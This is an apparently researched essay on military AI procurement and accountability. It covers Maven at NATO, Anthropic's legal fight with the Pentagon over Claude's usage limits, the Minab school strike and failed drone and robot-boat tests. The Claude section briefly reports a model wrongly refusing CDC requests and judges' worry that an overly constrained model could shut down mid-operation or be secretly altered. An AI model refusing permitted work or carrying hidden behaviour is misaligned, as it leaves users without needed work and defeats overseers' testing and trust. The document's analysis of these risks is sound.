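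Interoperability, the ability of different forces to share information and work together, was a strong reason to choose Maven. NATO's top commander in Europe is by custom an American officer who also heads US European Command, one of the first five commands covered by Palantir's 2024 contract. If the commander's two staffs used incompatible systems, they would have to copy targets from one to the other, which takes time and introduces errors. A European product would have needed to be much better to outweigh that advantage, which may be why NATO did not advertise a competition.

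Shared software can also spread mistakes. If American and NATO staff use the same model on similar images, their agreement about a target adds little confidence, just as two Patriot batteries could both show the same false missile track in 2003. NATO could reduce this risk by having an ally identify important targets with different software or without any. It could also keep its own test images and run every new version on them before release, without affecting interoperability.

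### Claude and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The fullest public history of the relationship is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

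Before each new version of Claude entered operational use, the Pentagon and cloud companies tested it on prompts that imitated real work. They compared its responses with human responses and other baselines. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests.

Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

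Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. The company did not publish a failure rate for Claude in autonomous warfare. It objected to mass surveillance more on grounds of law and democratic values, but also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

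The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic had offered exceptions only if officials called the company in real time to ask for them. His objection was reasonable, because a commander can hardly call a software company during an attack. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

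The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over who would decide on future uses, rather than over a weapon the Pentagon was ready to field. A promise to obey the law would not have settled Anthropic's worry about reliability, because neither US law nor Directive 3000.09 prohibits autonomous weapons or sets a maximum failure rate for them.

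Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran began the next day, and when a missile hit a school in Minab, commentators speculated that Claude had helped choose the target. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

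### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law at issue in California defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although the regulations assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

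The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore act without showing that the company meant harm. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail.

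An unwanted refusal is a type of failure. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners corrected the problem. In a military operation, a refusal could lead to deaths, just as a false alarm could.

The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. In the California case, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that an installed model does not change by itself. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left trust in the company as the only difference.

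Tests can measure ordinary refusals, but they are much less likely to reveal deliberately hidden behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Trust in the supplier therefore matters, and officials are entitled to consider it. But a supplier's open refusal of two uses does not show that it would sabotage the others.

The judges' doubts about the technology also support Anthropic's warning. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said at the May hearing that the model was still unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted. He was explaining why the Pentagon might see a risk in buying from Anthropic, but an unpredictable model is at least as risky when it controls a weapon, whoever sells it.

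The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their military work. Other federal agencies may still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

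### What to do with a seller's warning

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) argues that Anthropic's warning deserves weight because sellers rarely tell a customer that their product is unfit for a use the customer wants to pay for. Military contractors have every incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, and the government shields them from most liability for defects.

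Crootof goes too far when she infers from Anthropic's warning that generative AI as a whole is far too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Anthropic knows its own model best, but it did not publish test results that others could check, and it had motives besides concern about reliability, including its founding principles and reputation for caution. The warning was a good reason to investigate, but it didn't establish how often Claude would fail.

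The Pentagon could have asked which tasks Anthropic had tested, under what conditions, and how often Claude failed. It already had a process for testing new versions without the company's involvement, and it could have added scenarios that required the model to tell fighters from civilians or to stop when its orders became unclear. The department could then have avoided a dangerous purchase if the results were bad, or used good results as evidence to put to Anthropic or to judge other models.

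The Pentagon should also respond differently to a warning than to a contractual restriction. It can take a warning seriously and still insist that elected governments, not companies, decide how to fight. Hegseth was right that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations, but he could have protected that principle without declaring the company a security risk. He could have bought Claude for the uses both sides accepted and found another supplier for the rest, or ended the contract.

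Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon should ask each of them for the same test results, because their silence is not evidence that their models are reliable. A buyer needs suppliers to volunteer what they know about failures, which Thales did not do for Watchkeeper's landings in cloud. Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October court filing that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

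Warnings about AI also go out of date. Amodei was describing the versions of Claude that existed in early 2026, and later versions may be better at some military tasks and worse at others. A buyer that accepts a warning should record which version it covers and repeat the tests when the seller replaces the model. The seller should also have to record the version and repeat the tests before it keeps a restriction on grounds of reliability. Otherwise, a restriction could remain in the contract because of failures that the new model doesn't have.

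## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles apparently hit the building they were aimed at, but American intelligence still listed it as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) years after it had become a school.

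US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, had used the Maven Smart System to prepare its targets, and critics soon blamed AI. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so outsiders rely largely on anonymous officials. Bloomberg published the fullest accounts, which the Los Angeles Times ran in June as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

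### The number of dead

| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | at least 157 | "the vast majority" |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian officials, May | more than 175 | no separate figure |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports the UN's and the prosecutor's figures. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) reports Amnesty's. Amnesty and the prosecutor may have used the same list, since their figures match. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported the total Iranian officials were giving in May.

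State media reported that the strike killed 168 children and 14 teachers, while *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave 168 as the minimum for everyone killed. The best-documented total is about 157. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, identified victims by name from dozens of sources and reconstructed family trees to match children with parents who had also died.

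### An outdated record

In 2013 the building and the IRGC base next to it were part of one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, and the work appears to have been finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, Bloomberg reported. The tool was not linked to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official record the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none corrected the entry. The public record does not show whether the 2019 analyst had any formal way to press for a correction. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth that question in July.

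Because the MIDB entry was not corrected, the school was probably also missing from a second safeguard, the military's lists of places it must not attack. MIDB is the baseline for these no-strike lists, and it still described the building as a naval facility.

The Pentagon had known for years that MIDB was weak. The database dates from the 1980s, and people often have to update it by hand. GAO wrote in 2020 that the database could not meet current needs, and its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Former officials told Bloomberg that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical targets there.

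Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported in March that Centcom had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. This explains why the school was a possible target, but not why nobody ruled it out. If officers know that a database contains many old records, they have to decide how thoroughly to check a record before striking the target.

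The number of other incorrect records is also unclear. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so one mistaken building would be an error rate of under 0.1%. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the error at the school came to light only because people died there. If an outdated record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, the public would probably never have heard about it. Investigators could get a better estimate by comparing the records for a random sample of 300 first-day targets with images from February 2026. Even if all 300 were correct, up to about 1% of the whole list, or ten buildings in 1,000, could still be wrong.

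### Through Maven and the reviews

In the last days of February, the administration wanted an attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The IRGC's naval force was high on Centcom's list. Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

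It is unclear from these accounts whether Maven ranked the school highly or a person picked it from a list that Maven had merely organised. The software's published accuracy figures are little help because they measure how well it spots objects in images, whereas the Minab error was already in the stored record.

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before a strike. According to The New Indian Express, which summarised Bloomberg's findings, confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Several approvals add little assurance if all the reviewers start from the same record. For example, a lawyer can decide whether a naval facility is a lawful target without checking that the building is a naval facility.

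Centcom could also order target vetting, an optional step in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the first day of a war would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the attack, but no published account establishes that it vetted this one.

### The missing civilian-harm review

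After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up a programme to prevent such mistakes. Its staff helped commanders plan attacks, map the civilians near a target and find less dangerous ways to strike it. Crootof says about 166 people were hired, and Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, says around 200 were assigned to the work in total.

Hegseth then dismantled most of the programme. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all. Centcom's team fell from ten people to one, although it later refilled a few posts.

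No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials blamed both the cuts and a separate decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who advised the programme, is one of the few critics with inside experience to speak under his own name. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), he blamed a failure of basic targeting standards.

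Bloomberg's sources did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but even a simple one might have. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. At five minutes a target, searching for 1,000 targets this way would take about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten people.

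### Alerts about old intelligence

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which implies that it did not. CNN's sources, by contrast, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts that old records needed checking, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly (summarised in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

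Both accounts could be true. Straight Arrow News reported that the alerts were in MIDB and MARS, so Maven may have imported the records without displaying the alerts prominently, or at all. Senior commanders may have seen warnings that the staff preparing the lists did not. An alert about a record's age is also much less specific than a finding that a naval facility now has a playground.

There may have been too many alerts for any one to stand out. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, because analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 targets carried an alert and three of those 600 records were badly wrong. An officer who dismissed every alert would be right about 597 of them but would send missiles at three wrong buildings.

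A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that neither the data in Maven nor the job of finding faults in it was the company's responsibility, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

After the strike, Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. This suggests that Maven lacked such a check in February and that Palantir could build one within months, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon had asked for one earlier. If the contract never required it, the software may have worked as ordered, and the mistake was to use it without another check on the age of the data.

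The role of language models is even less certain. Maven includes Anthropic's Claude, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve the functions that use Claude.

### Why staff may have relied on Maven

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg could not explain why staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence. Automation bias is one possible reason. Psychologists divide the mistakes it causes into errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the officials are right about Minab, the strike was partly the result of an error of omission.

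In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The students knew that the instruments were always correct. When the aid failed to prompt them, students responded to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it even though the instruments contradicted it.

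The students had the right answer in front of them. Centcom's reviewers may not have had a recent image on their screens, so looking for the error would have taken more effort. But they were professionals deciding whether to fire missiles and had much more reason to check.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, more than 550 people briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to classify it and decide whether to fire. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their minds. They usually reversed their choice when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing, although the researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong.

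The task was deliberately hard, and people who are unsure have some reason to listen to a second opinion. The experiments are better evidence that people can't recognise useless advice when nobody tells them the results, and targeting staff often don't learn the results either.

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as belonging to their own side or an enemy, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the general public, so the result may not apply to officers, but it suggests that the lack of formal training on Maven was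 a risk.

### The pace of the first day

The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack made every other weakness worse. The New Indian Express reported that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly beforehand and that staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

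Commanders had reason to hurry, because hitting many military sites at once gives an enemy less time to disperse its forces or fire back, and delay could have led to American and Israeli deaths. This argument is strongest for missile launchers and ships, which move, but the Minab building had been in the same place for over a decade. Among fixed sites, commanders could have attacked only those checked recently on the first day and left the rest until somebody had looked at a new image. Centcom might have lost some surprise, but it could still have struck a supposed office or barracks on the third day.

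Maven made the larger list possible. If staff could prepare only 200 targets in the time available, they would presumably choose the most important ones and know more about each. When software removes that limit, the slower checks become the bottleneck. Commanders must then either add reviewers or accept less review, and the Pentagon had cut the number of reviewers.

### Who gets the blame

Albergotti reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed the strike on the thousands of people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it could have compared the images or searched the internet. The Pentagon evidently sees some merit in this argument, since it introduced an AI project in June to check targets in a similar way. But Maven was in use in February and did not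 prevent the strike. In Albergotti's article, Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, warned of becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs".

Crootof agrees that the technology shouldn't be blamed, but she holds the Pentagon responsible for how it designed the targeting process. Her view is more convincing than blaming "humans", because that word includes both an analyst who spotted the school and a commander who ignored an alert.

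Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

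The people most exposed to blame for the Minab strike are the analysts who left MIDB uncorrected and the staff who passed the target on. Some of them may have been careless. But the analyst in 2019 had recorded what changed, and the reviewers in 2026 had a tight deadline, a database with known faults and software whose limits they apparently misunderstood. More senior people are responsible for those conditions. The Pentagon has not announced any disciplinary action.

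Blaming a machine, or something as vague as "outdated intelligence", can also shield everyone involved. An investigator can guard against this by asking who knew about each weakness and could have changed it. The DIA could have connected its databases, Centcom could have ordered a new image of the site, and Hegseth could have kept the civilian-harm staff. Palantir could have told users plainly that Maven did not check the age of its data, and may have done so.

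A UN fact-finding mission looked at the conduct of the United States as a whole. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded American forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission found no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev, so it probably did not see the targeting file. Reuters also reports that the mission believed the US was relying on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. The American accounts don't mention this, and if it is correct, the old database entry only partly explains the strike.

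### Named and anonymous evidence

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Walls separated the school from the base by about 2017 | Commercial satellite images |
| US missiles hit the school | Anonymous American officials and the UN mission; publicly, Centcom has only "correlated" the attack with US strikes |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019 | Anonymous sources |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Anonymous officials involved in the inquiry |
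| Commanders set aside alerts | Three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Anonymous officials involved in the inquiry |
| No evidence shows that Maven was at fault | Palantir, which has an interest in the answer |

Bloomberg's sources had direct knowledge of the inquiry, which makes them better placed than most anonymous officials, though they said they could not share everything. Bloomberg and CNN agree about the unconnected tool and the smaller civilian-harm team, but they may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings.

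### Kabul in 2021

Officials were also confident at first that the Kabul strike had hit a military target. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone fired on a white car that crews had followed for about eight hours. Officials announced that they had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives. The New York Times found that the strike had killed ten members of one family. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

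| | Kabul | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10, including 7 children | about 157, including 123 children |
| How the error arose | Crews misread live video of a moving car | Staff used an old record of a building |
| Early official position | The car carried explosives | President Trump suggested Iran was to blame |
| Pentagon admits a mistake | After 19 days | Not by early December, after 280 days |
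| Public findings | Summary after 66 days | None |

The military had evidence of civilian deaths very soon after both the Kabul and Minab strikes. Documents released in 2023 show that analysts watching the Kabul strike reported possible civilian casualties within minutes. The Associated Press (2026) quotes an official who said the military had evidence "almost immediately" that missiles had struck the school site in Minab.

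In Kabul, journalists refuted the official explanation by interviewing Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and following his day through security camera footage. They had less evidence at Minab. Video and satellite images established that the building was a school and that an American missile probably hit it, but they can't show why the school was on a target list, because that evidence is in classified databases.

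Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented a summary of the Kabul inquiry in November 2021, but his full report stayed classified and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He recommended giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the choice of target. Such a person might have helped at Minab, given a recent image and enough time to look at it.

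### An inquiry without a report

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to investigate, and the general submitted a report in April. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, and that the inquiry was nearing its end. In July, Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for the complete investigation and an unclassified version, which they had still not received.

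Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that Centcom had not ordered the last of the three stages of damage assessment that normally follow a major strike. In that stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the available intelligence. The first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. An American official replied that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage because agencies involved in the strike should not take part. That is a fair point about the DIA, whose data was at fault, but the inquiry could have used the DIA's analysis as evidence without letting the agency judge the case.

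Cohen's sources also said that Centcom had let only a handful of officers see the interviews, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. Witnesses may need confidentiality, but Centcom could have circulated a warning about old records without naming anyone.

Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report should not appear before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not publicly released it by early December. The House's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon can delay that deadline by continuing to call the investigation "ongoing", so a fixed date would work better.

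### The logs that could settle it

Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Some motives may stay unclear, but the software's part should be fairly easy to establish if Centcom kept its records. Investigators would need:

- the full history of the MIDB entry, with the date of each review and the images that analysts used
- the 2019 remark and a list of everyone who opened it
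- the version of Maven in use, its settings and the exact data it imported about the site, including any alert
- Maven's ranking of the site and any text that a language model wrote about it
- a record of what each reviewer saw, how long they spent and who dismissed an alert
- the contract, manuals and training material that described what Maven would check

With these, engineers could load the February data into the same version of Maven and see whether a warning appeared. They could then mix 300 records known to be out of date with several thousand current ones, and count how many old records the system flagged and how many current ones it flagged by mistake. Running the same test on Palantir's new function would show how much detection had improved.

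The results would help to divide responsibility. If Maven received an alert and failed to display it, Palantir and the officials who accepted the software would have to explain why. If a clear warning appeared and somebody dismissed it, the focus should be on that person and whoever set the deadline. If no alert reached Maven and nobody had instructed it to check the data, the contract and training records would show whether Centcom's staff had any grounds for expecting such a check.

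## Drones and robot boats bought after failed tests

Small drones and uncrewed boats put no crew at risk, and many are cheap enough that armed forces expect to lose them in large numbers. Buyers can therefore accept failure rates that would be intolerable in a Patriot battery. Since 2023 the United States and Germany have ordered such systems from young companies, including Anduril, Saronic, Helsing and Stark. Several American systems failed in tests that became public, and the Pentagon kept buying from their makers.

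### Replicator's missed target

The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme on 28 August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon wanted "attritable" systems, meaning comparatively cheap ones that it could afford to lose. Ideally, shooting one down would cost an enemy more than the Pentagon had paid for it.

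The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the Replicator deadline, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The official is probably T.S. Allen, who ran the programme's first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Allen, who left in the summer of 2025, said "thousands more" were on contract, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The Pentagon declined to give its own total. In June 2025, Hegseth had told Congress that the Pentagon had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands, according to Responsible Statecraft.

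The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed software failures, unreliable hardware, manufacturing delays and trouble getting different companies' drones to work together. Some of the chosen systems were unfinished or still only concepts, according to radio station WJBC's summary of the Journal's report. The Pentagon could not have tested the concepts before choosing them. Replicator's headline target also counted only the number of systems delivered, so an unreliable drone counted as much as a reliable one.

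The Pentagon moved the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group received $226 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027. All but $1 billion of that request depended on a separate budget bill, Breaking Defense reported in *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). By late November the bill had little chance of passing before Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

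Deliveries have increased, but attack drones and uncrewed vessels make up only a small part of the headline total. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year. Over 24,000 of them were for defence against drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. The rest included about 1,300 attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

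### Three accidents with robot boats

Ukraine has badly damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet with explosive boats that cost about $250,000 each and that operators mostly steer by remote control. The US Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without a person commanding them, which are harder to build and could cost a few million dollars each.

In May 2025, 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their commands and automatically idled as the Navy tried to launch them. Personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody immediately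 corrected and checked the software configuration.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that, according to Anduril, "several" boats needed a tow because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. The Journal's wording suggests that all 30 boats stopped. Either way, the boats shared their software, so this was closer to one failure than to 30 independent ones.

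Two more accidents followed that summer, both involving boats made by BlackSea Technologies. In one, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, whose captain was thrown into the water and rescued. In the other, off California in July, a boat stalled during a demonstration of the Pentagon's best autonomous vessels. While officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. One of the two boats was made by BlackSea and the other by Saronic.

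David Jeans of Reuters obtained videos of the collision and found a person with direct knowledge of both summer accidents, who blamed a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. On these boats, one company's program may issue commands that another company's control system has to carry out. Each company can test its own product thoroughly and still miss a fault in how they interact. Whoever combines the products is responsible for testing them together, and the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit had arranged these trials.

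After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause alone does not show that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

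The May and July accidents also show a weakness in the common safety rule that a boat should stop when its commands make no sense. The rule is sensible for a boat alone on the water, but in a crowded exercise or a shipping lane it is safe only if every other vessel can detect the stopped boat and steer around it, which the second boat in July did not do.

### From speedboats to 30 larger vessels

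By August 2025 the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. In March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that it was using the boats on patrols in the war against Iran. *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) reports that they had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles. It also cites a source who said that another boat had recently become inoperable in a failed test in the Middle East.

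The patrol figures give an average speed of about five knots, so they are little help in judging how the boats behave at the speeds of the July collision. The 450 hours of patrols are also too few to establish much about reliability. Even if nothing serious went wrong in that time, the boats could still have a serious failure as often as once every 150 hours (at 95% confidence). Using them for patrols was still a reasonable way to limit the risk, since there was no sign that the Navy had used them in attacks.

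In September 2026 the Navy ordered 30 much larger uncrewed vessels at an average of $40 million each. Saronic, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Galliano Marine Services will build ten each, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026). This time the Navy tested boats from seven companies before choosing. Each boat had to follow the international rules for preventing collisions and cover more than 360 nautical miles in roughly 26 hours, with a single input from an operator. The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B* reports that one company did not meet the requirements.

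These trials addressed the main worry raised by the July collision, and Saronic's part in that accident was not a good reason to exclude the company if its new vessel passed. But 26 hours is short for a ship meant to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours. A vessel that breaks down on average once every 100 hours would have a 77% chance of completing the trial but only a 37% chance of completing the voyage.

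The Navy's next round of trials will drop the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea. Christopher Miller, the acting head of the programme, said he wanted to keep enough companies in the competition. Dropping the two requirements makes sense if some of the Navy's missions don't need a fast ship, and it doesn't amount to tolerating collisions. In June, GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) identified leadership and organisational problems in the Navy's robotic programmes. In August, the Navy fired the programme's head after eight months, and Miller took over.

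### Anduril's defence of failure

Anduril makes drones as well as software. Its winged Altius drone can conduct surveillance or carry explosives, and the Pentagon chose a version for Replicator. In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius over Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second spiralled to earth in a separate test, according to an Air Force summary described in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

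On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase worth up to $50 million, as part of a contract for testing, training and support. Officials must have prepared the contract earlier, so the timing doesn't prove that they ignored a crash. But the demonstration's result came too late to influence the order.

Anduril's drones had already had trouble in Ukraine. Reuters' sources said the company sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance helicopters early in the war and about 100 Altius drones in 2023. Russian jamming frustrated the soldiers who used the first Ghosts. One source said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and jammed satellite navigation could throw the drones off their flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone was having problems with jamming at the time.

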